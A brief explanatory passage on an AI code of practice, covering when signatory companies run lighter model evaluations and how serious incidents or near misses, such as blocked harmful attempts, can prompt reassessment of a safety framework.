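Companies that sign the code of practice agree to run lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life. They may define these points by time, training compute, who can use the model, how much computing power it has when it runs or what it can act on. The code also lists serious incidents and near misses among the possible reasons to reassess a company's safety framework. A blocked attempt at serious harm could be such a near miss, but a company that records only completed violations wouldn't know about it.
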